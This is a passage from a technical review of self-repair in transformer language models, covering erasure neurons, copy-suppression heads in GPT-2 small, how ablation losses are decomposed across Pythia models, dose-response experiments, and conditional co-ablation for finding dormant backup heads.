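Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in such a layer barely change, while the other 40% shift by small amounts that tend to cancel out. The top few neurons can therefore add up to more repair than the whole layer provides. In three of the four models they examined, the neurons that compensated most were typically ones that had been erasing. In Llama-7B, this held on average only for the top neuron, so some of the others must have compensated in another way.

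The neurons that compensate also differ from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where Pythia-160M repaired the ablated head most, and listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. The same neurons often recurred within a prompt, perhaps because each one suppresses a particular group of related tokens and a passage keeps returning to the same subject. Any short list of the neurons that compensate for a given head would therefore have to depend on the text.

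McGrath and colleagues raise another reason such neurons are hard to label. A neuron that responds to what earlier layers have computed may have no clear meaning in terms of the words in the prompt.

Erasure also occurs between whole neighbouring layers. Where Patrawala and colleagues found it, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. Their interventions showed that the second layer's correction grows roughly in proportion to the first layer's output, so weakening the first layer should weaken the correction too. Models learn this pattern during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. It is less clear how many lost logits this restores, because the corrections are strongest in the first two-thirds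 of the layers, and Patrawala and colleagues measured the vectors that layers write, which may have little effect on the next token's score.

### Copy suppression

One of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, head 10.7, has an unusually thorough explanation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, who write its name as L10H7, studied what it does on ordinary web text as well as on sentences about Mary and John. They found one main role, which works in three steps:

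1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. It writes a vector that lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

In step 2, the head compares the stream at the current position with the earlier tokens. Earlier components have been raising the score of "love", so the stream contains a direction for it, and the head's weights match that direction to the word "love" in the text. McDougall and colleagues tested this matching for the whole vocabulary using the weights alone. They gave the head a pure prediction of one token and computed how strongly it would attend to each token in the vocabulary. For about 96% of tokens, the predicted token itself scored highest.

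They tested step 3 in a similar way, by computing what the head writes when it attends to a single token. For 85% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, the figure was 78%.

To test how much of the head's behavior this rule explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept only the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the attended token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages. They then used KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the resulting predictions with the intact model's. The difference was 23.1% as large as when they replaced the head's entire direct contribution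 with its average. By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does, and 88.1% on the 1% of tokens where the head matters most.

That is a high figure for a one-sentence rule applied to arbitrary text. But the rule describes what the head does when it is active, and McDougall and colleagues do not claim to predict exactly when it will be active or how strongly. The measurement also takes the model's intermediate predictions as given, so anyone using the rule to work out the head's output on a new prompt would first need to know what the earlier layers predict there.

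Self-repair follows from the three steps. In the example with Mary and John, the name movers in layer 9 raise the logit of "Mary". Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit somewhat, though not enough to change the answer. Ablating the name movers leaves a much weaker prediction of "Mary" in the stream, so the head attends to that name less and subtracts less from its logit. Gupta and colleagues explain that without the signal from the name movers, suppressing heads attend about equally to the right and wrong names, so they no longer suppress the right one in particular.

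The same mechanism also compensates for the loss of a suppressing head. If head 10.7 is missing, the prediction it would have suppressed is still there when head 11.10 runs one layer later. Head 11.10 is a copy suppressor too, so it often suppresses that prediction more than it otherwise would.

McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers and compared the contributions of all later heads before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change, and backup heads accounted for much of the rest. When the name movers copy a name, backup heads attend to it less and negative heads attend to it more. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend more to the name and raise its logit more, while the negative heads attend less to it and lower its logit less.

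The two types of head also depend on different parts of the signal. McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of the correct name. Most backup heads hardly responded, so they must depend on something else the name movers write. Even the negative heads depended only partly on the removed part. "Suppresses whatever the model is predicting" therefore describes head 10.7's effect on the output well, but doesn't fully describe what the head reads.

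### An exact account of the loss

Gupta and colleagues combine these changes in a single equation for what happens when they ablate the heads that retrieve the correct name:

harm = deficit − released suppression − backup response − normalisation.

The deficit is the direct contribution the ablated heads lost, and the harm is how far the difference between the two names' logits falls. Released suppression is the change in the copy-suppression heads' contribution. The backup response is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation is what remains after counting every component's change with the original divisor. The last three terms add up to the total repair, and any of them can be negative, which adds to the harm.

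In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten retrieval heads with the largest contributions. The total repair was 0.97 logits. Released suppression supplied 0.32 and the backup response 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation:

harm = deficit − 0.32 − 0.51 − 0.14 = deficit − 0.97.

About a third of the repair therefore came from heads that had been suppressing the answer, and roughly half from the backup response. In the intact model, the suppressing heads lowered the difference by 0.41 logits, so the 0.32 recovered from them was already most of what ending their suppression could add. When Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty heads or more, the backup response was at least twice as large as the gain from reduced suppression. With the largest ablations they plotted, the correct name still had the higher logit on average, although the remaining components' original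 contributions would have given the wrong name the higher logit.

The equation always balances because its terms are defined to cover every change. The informative part is the size of each term, which depends on how one sorts the components. Gupta and colleagues identified copy-suppression heads with weight tests similar to those of McDougall and colleagues. If the tests miss a suppressing head, the release of its suppression counts as backup. Anti-erasure by MLP neurons also counts as backup. The "backup response" term therefore includes more than heads that take over a task.

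The sources of repair vary considerably across the six Pythia models. The table breaks down the repair for the ablations described earlier, with the backup response split into attention heads and MLP layers.

| Parameters | Released suppression | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Total repair (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.864 |
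| 1 billion | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | 1.021 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | 0.783 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.412 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.268 |
| 12 billion | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.270 |

The three smallest models all made up the full loss, but in different ways. The 410-million-parameter model relied mostly on released suppression. In the next two models, the copy-suppression heads contributed almost nothing, and other attention heads did nearly all of the compensating. A single head was enough to cover 90% of the positive response among these other heads in the 1-billion-parameter model, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model needed 14. How one model compensates is therefore a poor guide to how the next will, even for one task in one family with identical training data.

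Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the responding heads depend directly on the retrieval heads' output. They removed that output from the input of selected later heads and left it in place everywhere else. The copy-suppression heads again subtracted less, as expected if they use that output directly. The backup heads, which had contributed more after the full ablation, hardly changed or contributed slightly less. Their response seems to depend on changes elsewhere in the network, so an account of how a retrieval head affects its backup would have to include the components between them.

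### Repair in larger models

Ablating ten heads removes more direct contribution in some models than in others, so Gupta and colleagues also estimated how much each Pythia model would repair if the ablated heads lost exactly 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model would repair about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the heads lost. At 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits would go unrepaired.

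Part of the reason is that the largest model has less suppression to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the copy-suppression heads lowered the difference between the names by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its final value. In the largest model, they lowered it by 0.2 logits, or about 5%. When only released suppression is counted, 27% of the 0.5-logit deficit remained in the smaller model and nearly 90% in the largest.

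Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models build up too strong a preference for the correct name and then reduce it. They measured the preference after each layer by applying the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at that point. In the four smaller models, the preference rose above its final value and then fell. In the two largest, it was highest at the end. Suppression and overshoot also tended to develop together during training. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody intervened on the training and because the overshoot in the averages disappears when the correct name is compared with the whole vocabulary instead of with the other name.

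Total repair can be smaller in large models even if their components respond no less. Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablations from the table while holding the main backup heads at their original outputs. This increased the harm in every model. The increase was 0.30 logits in the largest, although the table shows a net response of only 0.07 from attention heads other than the copy suppressors. When they also held the copy-suppression heads fixed, the harm in each of the three largest models exceeded the original deficit. Many heads may respond in large models, with some of their changes cancelling, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation. If so, measuring only the net repair would make the components in a large model seem more independent than they are.

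The downward trend in repair also appeared when Gupta and colleagues compressed the weights of the retrieval heads instead of ablating them. The evidence is limited to one retrieval task and to older models, from 2022 and 2023. The reported uncertainty covers variation between prompts but not between separately trained models of the same size. Neighbouring models in the table differ enough that retraining one might noticeably change its row.

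## Whether compensation is a reaction to damage or a fixed response

Ablation does not change a network's weights, so every component after the ablated one still computes the same function, but on a different input. Whether self-repair is a reaction to damage therefore depends on how those functions respond to their inputs. A later component might respond in proportion to an earlier one's output on every forward pass, in which case researchers can predict its behaviour after an ablation from its behaviour in the intact network. Or it might be inactive over the whole normal range of inputs and become active only when the earlier component's output is missing, in which case studying the intact network would not reveal this response.

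### A switch and a line

In the toy model of McGrath and colleagues, later components add f to another component's contribution x. Erasure, f = −x, is a fixed response because the same rule applies to every value of x. Their self-repair function reacts to damage, since f is 0 when x has its intact value u and switches to u when x has any other value.

A third function, f = u − x, describes a backup that increases gradually as x decreases. The table gives f for each function when x is intact, halved and removed.

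| Value of x | Erasure, f = −x | Switch | Gradual backup, f = u − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (intact) | −u | 0 | 0 |
| u/2 (halved) | −u/2 | u | u/2 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | u | u |

An ordinary ablation compares only the top and bottom rows, where the switch and the gradual backup behave identically. They differ in the middle row, where half of x is gone. There the switch overshoots and the output is 1.5u, while the gradual backup keeps the output at u.

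In both erasure and gradual backup, f rises by one unit for every unit that x loses, and only the starting level differs. A component that cancels and one that takes over can therefore follow the same kind of rule, and neither has to detect damage.

McGrath and colleagues found that, across prompts, compensation grew roughly linearly with the direct effect they had removed. The switch would produce the same pattern, because it adds more on prompts where u is larger. To distinguish a switch from a linear response, one has to vary how much is removed on the same prompt.

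### The dose experiment

Ahmad and colleagues varied the amount this way in their true-or-false experiment on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They call the one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict the "core".

Suppose a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and let m be the midpoint between them. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

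m − (λ/2)(a′ − a),

where λ, the dose, is the position on their scale from +1 (normal) to −1 (the partner's value). Any replacement value v lies at λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a). If the replacement comes from a random statement in a balanced set, the dose is close to a coin flip between +1, which changes nothing, and −1, which inverts the signal. Some of the variation that earlier studies saw between replacements may therefore have been variation in dose.

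They then measured how later components responded. They picked the candidates from the weights alone, taking neurons and parts of attention heads whose output raises or lowers the scores of words about truth and falsity. A candidate's contribution, E, is how far the correct verdict's lead falls when its activation is replaced with the one it has on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to the mirror-image dose. Between +1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed

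E = own + γλ.

The term "own" is the component's contribution at dose 0, when the core no longer distinguishes true from false. The slope γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal and does so less as that signal weakens. A relay has a positive slope and passes the signal on, so it contributes less when the core does.

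One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of the Gemma model. On false statements, its own term is −0.10 and its slope is −0.73. The line therefore predicts a contribution of −0.83 in the intact model, −0.10 with the core's signal neutralised, and +0.62 with the signal inverted (dose −1). The measured values were −0.72 in the intact model and +0.61 with the signal inverted. The neuron pushes against the core throughout, and its contribution changes sign because the core pushes towards the wrong verdict at dose −1. Someone who saw only the two measured values might conclude that the neuron had stopped opposing the core.

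If a component responded like a switch, its contribution would stay at the intact value as the dose fell from +1, then jump at some threshold. If the threshold were at 0, the contribution would not yet have changed at a dose of +½, where the line predicts a quarter of the total change. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to measurements at +1, 0 and −1, and fixed them before running the doses +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new averages with a typical error of 9% of each component's range, and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

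Of the 81 candidates after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13 candidates, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The way the candidates were chosen may partly explain the high share of counterweights.

Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the direction in which the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it correlates about equally well with a component's contribution in the intact model. Still, one would not expect it to correlate with the slopes if they were an artefact of the intervention.

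The evidence that the response is exactly linear is weaker than the evidence that it is gradual. Both held-out doses lie between doses used in the fit, so predicting them is interpolation. Other smooth curves did better than a straight line, with a quadratic reducing the squared error about sixfold. The response also levels off past full inversion, and only ten of the 68 components stayed on their lines. Finally, the measurements are averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements per model, so a neuron that switched abruptly, but at a different dose on each pair, could still produce a gentle slope.

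The results so far all come from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also concede that their results do not rule out what they call genuine gating, in which a component has almost no connection to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

### Doses in the name-mover circuit

They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with the sentences about Mary and John, for which other researchers had already chosen the components and described their roles. The core was now two name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, and they paired each sentence with a copy that swapped the names. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them.

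Seven of the ten heads followed the line, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had the steepest slope at −0.89, about seven times the next steepest. The other six were the name mover 10.0 and five heads listed as backups, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Two more backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded. With different reference values, all ten heads followed the line, so the count of seven is not firm.

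The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response that fell and then rose. Ahmad and colleagues traced the curve to head 10.7, which sits between head 11.10 and the core. When they moved head 10.7 along with the core, the response of head 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. A slope measured this way is therefore a fixed property of the network, but it depends on whatever lies between the head and the core as well as on the head itself.

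Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behaviour reported in 2022 is the release of a coupling that was active all along. This is convincing for head 10.7, but the experiment doesn't fully support it for the backup heads, because exchanging the names changes which name the core supplies without ever removing the name. Even at dose 0, the core's output is an equal mixture of what it writes for each name, so a head that becomes active when no name is supplied would have little to respond to. McDougall and colleagues' finding that most backup heads depend on something other than the name movers' direct support for the name supports the same doubt. The small slopes may mean that the test missed most of what activates these heads.

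### Correction between layers in undamaged models

Some of the best evidence for a fixed response comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who observed corrections between adjacent layers in undamaged models processing ordinary text. The models came from the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families. When they scaled the earlier layer's output, as the next layer received it, from zero to twice its normal size, the correction grew roughly in proportion.

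When a layer's output was set to zero, the next layer's output shifted from opposing it to pointing partly in the missing direction, most strongly in the early layers. Pure erasure, f = −x, would have written nothing at that point. The observed response is closer to the gradual backup in the table, and it suggests that one graded response can include both cancellation and replacement. Patrawala and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because removing a layer's whole output creates a state that never arises in normal use, and the boost may come from a separate mechanism.

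They also tested whether the later layer reduces everything the earlier one wrote. They used the later layer's Jacobian, a matrix that approximates how its output changes when its input changes slightly, to measure its response along the fifty directions that made up the largest parts of the earlier layer's output. The responses clustered around −1, where the later layer completely removes a unit added along that direction, and around +0.5, where it adds another half unit. In pairs of layers without the correction pattern, the responses clustered around zero.

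The correction is thus selective, and a single number for a whole layer would hide most of that selectivity. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For example, at the "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones.

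GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack this pattern. GPT-2 still repairs itself, so repair does not require this kind of correction between neighbouring layers. The responses of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small are also graded, but they come from one head cancelling one kind of prediction, often written more than a layer earlier.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Compensation also appears when the input text is damaged, which suggests that it is not only a response to interventions inside the model. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers, with attention layers but no MLP layers, to continue arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models saw only intact sequences in training. When Garg and Beck overwrote 40% of the numbers in testing, their ten-layer model still gave the right continuation about half the time.

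They then restored the model's internal states at chosen positions to their uncorrupted values, one layer at a time. At the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more, and in the last layers almost all of the effect came from restoring the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on reading and reasoning questions. Switching off half or all of the heads in any one layer of the ten-layer model barely reduced its accuracy on average, so recovery did not depend on a particular set of repair heads in one layer.

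This recovery involves no internal edit and no training on damaged text, but it isn't clearly self-repair. A sequence with gaps often still determines its continuation, so a model can answer correctly from the surviving numbers without any component doing more than usual. Garg and Beck did not compare each component's contribution before and after the corruption, and they describe their problem as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

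One of their results bears on whether the response is gradual or sudden. They moved the model's state in steps from its clean value towards its corrupted one and recorded the correct answer's logit. When the model recovered, the logit changed nearly in proportion to how far the state had moved. When it failed to recover, the logit deviated from proportionality roughly six to eight times more by the final layer. This fits a gradual response better than a repair mode that suddenly switches on. But in the arithmetic model, the recovered examples also stayed much closer to their clean states, and almost any smooth function looks straight over a short distance.

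### Evidence for recruitment

The main evidence that damage activates some heads comes from the backup heads, particularly from the path-cut test. In this test, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected later heads in the Pythia models. If a backup head simply read that output and offset it, removing it from the head's input should make the head contribute more, as ablating the retrieval heads does. The copy-suppression heads behaved this way, but the backup heads hardly responded, so the signal that activates them must come through other components.

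This rules out one simple version of the fixed-response account, at least for these heads in these models, but it doesn't show that the backup heads are switches. If an intermediate component responds in proportion to the retrieval heads, and a backup head responds in proportion to that component, then the backup head also responds in proportion to the retrieval heads. When Gupta and colleagues removed the first ten retrieval heads one at a time in Pythia-410M, the net backup response increased as the retrieval contribution declined. The increase looks gradual, but the net response is summed over many components and averaged over many prompts, and either could smooth out individual switches.

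Experiments that hold backup heads at their intact outputs confirm that the heads' responses matter, but do not show whether a head responds abruptly or linearly to damage. Gupta and colleagues ran this experiment in the Pythia models, and Gong and colleagues used the same kind of freezing to measure how much individual components contribute to repair. Both studies compare a component that is free to respond with one that is not. Distinguishing an abrupt response from a linear one would require gradually reducing the name movers' output while tracking a single backup head on a single prompt.

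The evidence so far supports different answers for different components. Copy suppression and many of the neurons that cancel earlier output respond gradually, and do so in the intact network. Backup heads respond indirectly, and it is not yet known whether their response is gradual.

### Why networks repair themselves

McGrath and colleagues point out that self-repair is odd from an engineering point of view, because it seems to waste parameters on protecting a network from ablations that never happen in use.

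Dropout is not a necessary cause of self-repair, since the Chinchilla model shows self-repair despite being trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2, and it may affect which kind of compensation a model learns. Patrawala and colleagues note that GPT-2 and Phi-3, which lack the correction pattern they describe, both have dropout built into their layers. However, two model families are too few to separate the effect of dropout from the effects of their other distinguishing features.

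McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training produces a natural form of dropout. Training adjusts all of a network's weights at once, and an update might occasionally break a component. A network whose other components could cover for the broken one would lose less performance while it recovered. Testing this would require finding such breakages in training records and checking whether repair develops in response, which none of the studies discussed here did. McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as a proposed cause, but do not work out how it would lead to repair.

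The puzzle mostly disappears for components that are already active in the intact network. If a head lowers overconfident predictions on every forward pass, its parameters are already useful, and the repair it provides after an ablation requires nothing extra. The correction between adjacent layers fits this view. It grew stronger during training even though weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks weights, works against anything that doesn't improve predictions. Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that small models first overshoot and then suppress the answer is a similar explanation. These explanations don't account for a backup head that contributes almost nothing until other heads are removed.

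Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis could explain such heads. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer updates the draft to reduce its error. Several heads in different layers can do the same job, such as copying a name. An earlier component writes a signal that a name is needed, and the first capable head copies the name and writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is ablated, the signal that a name is needed remains in the stream, and a later head responds to it.

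Rushing and Nanda tested parts of this. They gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backup heads then began to copy names, so they evidently have the ability and lack only the right input. In another test, the researchers added a head's own output back into the stream it reads. Some heads then contributed more, while others contributed less, with larger reductions as more of the output was added. One head that contributed less, in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, behaved as if its output signaled that the task was done.

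The hypothesis predicts that capable heads will compensate for one another, but nothing seems to compensate for previous-token heads or those that continue repeated sequences. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be too basic, or too complex, for layers to share. The path-cut test also counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. If the retrieval heads themselves wrote the signal that the task was done, hiding their output from a backup head should have activated that head. This did not happen in the Pythia models, so the signal would have to come from components in between.

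The last explanation is that self-repair is partly an artefact of the experiments. An ablation can put a network into a state that no text would produce, and nothing in training determined what it should do there. Rushing and Nanda first assumed models repaired themselves on purpose, but became more doubtful after finding that some of the repair comes merely from the final normalisation. They suspect other cases will be equally uninteresting, and recommend interventions that stay closer to normal operation, for example by avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

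An artefact of this kind cannot explain all the evidence. The corrections between adjacent layers occur without any intervention. In the dose experiment, the components already respond when the core activation is between +1 and −1, the range set by two ordinary statements. But that experiment still creates an unusual combination, because the core can indicate "false" while the rest of the network is processing a true statement. The artefact explanation is harder to dismiss for backup heads, because the evidence that they take over comes almost entirely from networks with several important heads removed at once.

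## Backup heads that show nothing while the network is intact

An experiment that removes one component at a time can easily overlook a head that contributes almost nothing until other heads are missing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relates the problem to an old puzzle about causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Either rock would break it, so the bottle still breaks if one throw is taken away. Heimersheim and Nanda's toy network with two sufficient components has the same structure.

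In a variant of the puzzle, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples. Preempted causes are easier to find than simultaneous ones, because researchers can remove the components they already know about and see which others begin to matter. With simultaneous causes, it isn't clear where to start. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous causes in a large language model. Several causes of the same output usually add up in these models, so each still has a measurable effect.

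### Interactions between two components

Let d(A) be the fall in the logit difference after ablating A alone, and d(A, B) the fall after ablating both A and B. The interaction between them is

I(A, B) = d(A, B) − d(A) − d(B).

The difference d(A, B) − d(A) is the drop caused by ablating B once A is gone. The interaction therefore measures how much more B matters without A than with it. The table shows this calculation for three networks in which A and B together produce a logit difference of 3.

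| How A and B produce the 3 logits | d(A) | d(B) | d(A, B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 1 and B adds 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Either one supplies all 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither supplies anything without the other | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) used mean ablation to measure the interaction between the three name movers and the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. On one prompt template, ablating the name movers caused a drop of 0.463 logits, and ablating the backups caused a drop of 0.350. If the effects were additive, ablating both groups would cause a drop of 0.813. The actual drop was 1.869, so the interaction was about 1.06.

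Two ablations can interact strongly without a backup head. Across eight prompt variants, ablating the two negative name movers raised the logit difference by 2.27, and ablating the name movers lowered it by 0.30. If these effects were additive, ablating both groups would have raised it by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14, an interaction of 1.83. Copy suppression accounts for this, since the negative heads have little left to suppress without the name movers.

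Erramilli also tried to predict the effects of 239 combinations of ablated heads. Adding up the separate effects of the three groups explained 75% of the variance. Including a term for the interaction with the backups raised this only to 77%, whereas a term for the interaction with the negative heads raised it to 89%. The backup interaction is large when both groups are removed entirely, but it matters much less when fewer heads are removed.

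### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues use the same idea to search for backups. The analyst first supplies a primary set S, the components already known to perform a task. The method, conditional co-ablation, then ablates each remaining head u twice, once in the intact model and once with S removed, and ranks the heads by

score(u) = E(effect of u without S) − E(effect of u with S present).

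For each prompt, E takes the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. E averages these variances over the prompts. A head that matters equally with and without S scores zero, however important it is. Computing E doesn't require the right answer, but E measures only the size of an effect, so a head that does more harm after S is removed can score as highly as one that helps more.

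Gong and colleagues prove that the change in u's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions with every non-empty subset of S. With three name movers, there are seven interactions: three with single name movers, three with pairs, and one with all three. Higher-order interactions can matter, for example when a head starts working only if two particular name movers are both missing. Its interaction with each of them alone is zero, so a search over pairs of heads would miss the head, but removing both name movers first would reveal it.

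### A backup and an irrelevant head that look identical

Gong and colleagues use the term "intact-state scores" for scores that depend only on three facts about a component in the intact model: its activation, how the output responds to a tiny change in that activation, and the effect of ablating the component alone. Their other proposition is that a backup and an irrelevant component can match on all three.

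The proof is a toy network. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal. A backup has activation b and an irrelevant component has activation n, and both equal 1 on the input in question. The logits are

base + [q + (1 − q)b] w,

where w is the set of changes to the logits that the primary set normally supplies. The irrelevant component's activation does not appear in the formula at all.

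While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Changing b slightly or setting it to 0 therefore leaves the output unchanged, and the same is true of n, so every intact-state score must be the same for both components. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating the backup removes all of w, while ablating the irrelevant component still changes nothing. Conditional co-ablation therefore gives the backup a positive score and the other component a score of zero.

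One such network is enough to prove that no score computed on the intact network can find every possible backup. The proof doesn't show that trained networks contain perfectly dormant heads, and the known backups in GPT-2 small are not perfectly dormant. In the intact model, for example, head 10.6 directly contributes 0.07 logits to the difference between the names, and removing the name movers raises this contribution to 0.21.

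### Results on GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues used zero ablation to compare the effects of removing the name movers, the backups, and both groups together. Removing only the name movers caused a small loss, 0.28 of 2.57 logits.

| Heads ablated | Separate effects, added up | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

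Removing all 11 heads together eliminated half of the logit difference, 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Someone who tested the heads one by one would attribute about a quarter of the logit difference to them. For random sets of 11 heads, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum of the separate effects.

To test whether the method could find the backups, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best intact-state score, 0.665, came from *AtP* (2024), which estimates ablation effects from gradients and tries to correct for effects that cancel. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave 0.758, so much of the gain comes from comparing effects before and after the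 removal. The gradient method also reached 0.938 when they used the difference between its scores before and after the removal.

Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight known backup heads ranked in the top eight, and six ranked in the top 20. The size of the advantage also depends on the type of ablation. With mean ablation, conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.753 for ablating one head at a time.

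Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which could favour any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and have weights that copy what they attend to, but contribute little in the intact model. On the five heads they found, conditional co-ablation reached 0.983, while single ablation reached 0.444, slightly worse than chance. This suggests that the advantage of conditional co-ablation does not come only from how Wang and colleagues chose the original eight heads.

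The backups also respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they used these as the primary set, the average AUC for the known backups fell to 0.40. It should have been much higher if the backups were reacting to damage in general.

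### Testing whether the backups carry the repair

A high rank doesn't prove that a head repairs anything, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. This kept the backups from compensating, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads.

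However, freezing heads is a poor way to choose between rankings. Freezing the top eight heads from the gradient method caused a loss of 1.36 logits, although none was a known backup, possibly because a suppressing head frozen at its output from the intact network keeps suppressing the answer.

The eight backups also supply only part of the repair. After the removal, their direct contribution rose by 1.11 logits, from 0.57 to 1.68, while the combined contribution of all the other remaining heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39.

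Gong and colleagues also reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, and the size of the backups' outputs grew by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. The average response is thus gradual, as in the dose experiment, though in both experiments averaging could hide abrupt individual switches.

Another test was whether the method could complete a circuit that lacked backups. The effect of removing the name movers differed by 0.47 logits between this circuit and the full model. Adding the method's top eight heads to the circuit reduced the gap to 0.24, slightly better than the 0.30 for the full documented circuit. A harder test compared removing the name movers and those eight heads with removing the name movers and the known backups. The two resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, against 1.24 when random heads were used in place of the eight. This modest improvement suggests that the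 method finds heads involved in the repair but doesn't reproduce the known set very closely.

Part of the difficulty may be that "backup" covers more than one kind of head. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated heads by replacing their outputs with those from sentences containing three unrelated names. After they ablated the name movers, the effect of ablating head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, and head 11.2 switched from hurting performance on the task to improving it. But heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, which Wang and colleagues also list as backups, had almost the same effect as before.

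### Results on other models

No other model has a documented list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues used less direct tests on eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads, which help continue repeated sequences, and then ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

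This is weak evidence that the method finds hidden backups. On four of the eight models, at least one intact-state score chose heads whose removal did more damage. Averaged across model families, the gradient method was slightly ahead, at 6.86 times the damage from removing random heads against 6.70. The chosen heads may already have been important in the intact network. Rushing and Nanda had noticed informally that heads of this kind do not seem to be repaired. If so, there may be few dormant backups to find.

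In twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues also compared each head's score with the repair lost by freezing that head. The correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12 across all twelve, so the score only weakly predicts how much repair an individual head provides outside the original task.

### Other ways to detect a dormant backup

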